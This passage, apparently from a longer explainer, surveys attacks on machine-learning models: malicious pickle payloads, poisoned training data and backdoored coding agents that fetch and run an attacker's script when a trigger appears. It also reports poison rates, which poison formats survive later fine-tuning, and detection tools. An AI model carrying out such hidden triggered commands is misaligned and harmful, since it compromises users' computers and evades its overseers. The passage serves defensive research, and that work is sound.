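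Both loaders blocked all 84 malicious files in the PickleBall test. Kellas and colleagues did not report a separate test of Sleepy Pickle, but a restricted loader checks which callables a file uses, regardless of what the payload is meant to do afterwards. In 2024, Trail of Bits called restricted loaders "ineffective" against dedicated attackers and recommended safetensors. That judgment seems too strong for the current loaders, although the flaw that let attackers bypass the weights-only setting in 2025 gives it some support.

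Using safetensors only for the model may not be enough. Trail of Bits points out that a malicious pickle doesn't have to contain a model, because its payload can alter another model loaded by the same program. The engineer might load the road-sign weights from safetensors and then open a pickled table of labels with Python's ordinary loader. A payload in that table could change the weights already in memory.

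An attacker can also skip the payload and publish the altered weights directly. Every loader will accept them, since they are only numbers. But an analyst who compares the stored weights with the lab's will see the difference, so a restricted loader at least forces the attacker to make the change detectable.

### Poisoned models that get code executed

Poisoning can also come first and lead to code execution later. Poisoned training data might teach a programming assistant to write code with a security flaw, which does no harm until a programmer accepts the code, somebody runs it and an attacker exploits the flaw. The computer at risk may belong to a customer who has never used the assistant. An attack through an agent needs fewer steps, because the agent can run the model's command within seconds.

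In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure or vulnerable code depending on the year stated in the prompt, and the backdoor survived later safety training. BadAgent, an attack from the same year, made agents carry out hidden actions such as downloading a trojan. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that BadAgent succeeded more than 85% of the time with no more than 500 malicious examples, but that those examples made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments. An attacker who can only post text on the web would control a far smaller share of the training data.

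Hu, Hu and colleagues studied that weaker attacker in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that works by typing commands, through fine-tuning, safety training and practice on command-line tasks, all with clean data. The planted behaviour was a command to fetch a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without touching the model again.

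The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target's computers. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command.

| Model size | Success with the natural file path | Success with the planted string |
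|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models trained without the poison never wrote the command. The poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. The attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and changed little in the later stages. In these small models, then, a backdoor from pretraining survived the training that followed, a question Souly and colleagues had left open.

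The attack's success depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poison. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command, success with the file path fell from 92.7% to 3.2% in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model a belief it can apply in new settings, while sample conversations teach it a pattern to copy, which clean conversations easily overwrite. The prose is also harder to spot when filtering training data.

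The 92.7% needs some care. If an agent writes the command with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)³².

This reaches 92.7% when *p* is about 8%. The average per attempt would be higher if some prompts worked much better than others, but a single request could still be far less likely to succeed than 92.7%. Hu and colleagues chose 32 attempts because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They also counted written commands, not infected computers, although a language model judged that 98.5% of the file-path commands would work.

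The 0.1% poison rate amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the planted string, the success rate in the largest model fell to 1.4%, based on a single training run. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant their gibberish backdoor, so a harmful action may be considerably harder to teach than gibberish. But the success rate rose with model size in every configuration, and commercial models are far bigger than these.

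*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more powerful attacker, who fine-tunes an existing open-weight model and publishes it as an improved coding model. When the trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a file, the model issues a request in the standard format that coding agents use for their tools, and the agent's software carries it out. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time across two models, three agent programs and three kinds of harm.

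That figure is the best result, and the researchers left out cases in which a person intervenes during the task. It also isn't comparable with the 92.7%, which allows 32 attempts. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the models worse at programming, but a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score, reversed most or all of the loss. Some of the backdoored models beat the clean version on standard tests, so an engineer choosing a model by its test scores might prefer the malicious one.

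Restricted loaders and safer file formats do not stop either attack, because nothing harmful happens during loading. Replacing the chat template would have stopped the timdedid attack, but it does not help here because the command comes from the weights. Defences work better between the model's output and the computer. Whatever the trigger, the model has to output the command before it can run, so the agent's software can ask for approval, refuse risky commands or run everything on an isolated machine. Hu and colleagues recommend such measures because nobody can guarantee clean training data.

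### A malicious loader and a backdoor in one download

In the first route that Siddiq and colleagues describe, an attacker copies a model and republishes it with malicious Python code. Such an attacker could also retrain the weights before uploading them.

Suppose the engineer downloads such a copy of the road-sign model. A Python file steals passwords during loading, and the safetensors file beside it contains weights with the yellow-sticker backdoor. The company's security team discovers the theft, deletes the Python file, reinstalls the laptop's operating system and changes the passwords. If the engineer then loads the same weights with the lab's genuine code, the laptop is safe, but the model still classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

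If a tester instead notices the misread sign first and replaces only the weights, the malicious Python file stays in the folder and runs the next time someone loads the model. The Python file steals passwords whatever the weights contain, and the weights give the same answers under any loader that handles them correctly.

Sleepy Pickle leaves the stored weights clean, so blocking its code also protects the model. But a security team that finds a malicious loader cannot tell from the loader alone whether the stored weights are clean. In Dark Reading, Brauchler calls conversion to safetensors "more of a Band-Aid" because the person who made the file may have trained a backdoor into the model. The safest response is to discard the whole download and get the model again from the lab, if the lab is trustworthy.

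None of the malicious uploads found on Hugging Face is known to have combined a loader with a backdoor in the weights. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because the people who found them were mostly looking for code. For example, the malicious script that HiddenLayer found in the imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter does not show whether the weights were genuine. The closest real parallel is the pair of Mir2k files that Düzgün found, which combined a hidden program with a harmful chat template, so removing either one would have left the other.

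### Counting by route and by result

The table classifies these attacks by route (how the attacker got in) and result (what changed). It also includes an ordinary password-stealing pickle and an ordinary backdoor for comparison. It assumes that the Sleepy Pickle payload only alters weights, that the agent runs the commands its model writes, and that the attacker made each backdoor by poisoning training data.

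| Attack | Route: code runs on loading | Route: poisoned training | Result: model's behaviour changes | Result: harmful action on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-stealing pickle | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sleepy Pickle | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Poisoned agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loader and backdoor together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow-sticker backdoor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
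| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

There are five malicious models here. A reviewer can count them correctly by listing each model once and recording its route and result separately. Adding the models that run code on loading to the models whose behaviour changed gives seven, because this counts Sleepy Pickle and the combined download twice. Adding the poisoned models to those that harmed a computer gives six, because this counts the poisoned agent and the combined download twice and leaves out Sleepy Pickle.

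A study that relies on one column can miss attacks even if it counts carefully. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) looked only for harmful actions on the computer. Its system, ModelShield, loads a model, gives it an artificial input where the format requires one, and watches the requests the model's program makes to the operating system. It flags harmful patterns, such as reading a password file and then sending data to a remote server. Among 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026, it found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face.

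ModelShield raised no false alarms on the files from the PickleBall test, but it missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. In 23 of those cases, the payload ran but did nothing that ModelShield classifies as harmful, and usually just printed text. Ignoring such payloads is sensible if the aim is to find working malware. But a payload can also change numbers in memory without making a suspicious request to the operating system, so ModelShield would probably pass the GPT-2-XL file. It would probably pass the poisoned agent too, because an artificial input is unlikely to contain the trigger and ModelShield does not run the commands a model writes. Ali and Case recommend using it alongside scanners that read the file. Those scanners might catch Sleepy Pickle's payload, but not a backdoor in the weights.

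Classifying attacks by the names researchers give them causes similar trouble. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) uses "weight poisoning" for attacks that directly edit a model's parameters. Sleepy Pickle's GPT-2-XL attack fits that description, but it would also belong in a survey of malicious pickles. Zhao and colleagues' title includes "Malicious Code Poisoning Attacks", so a reviewer searching for "poisoning" could count their 91 malicious models as poisoned, even though the study examined the code in those models and not what the models had learned.
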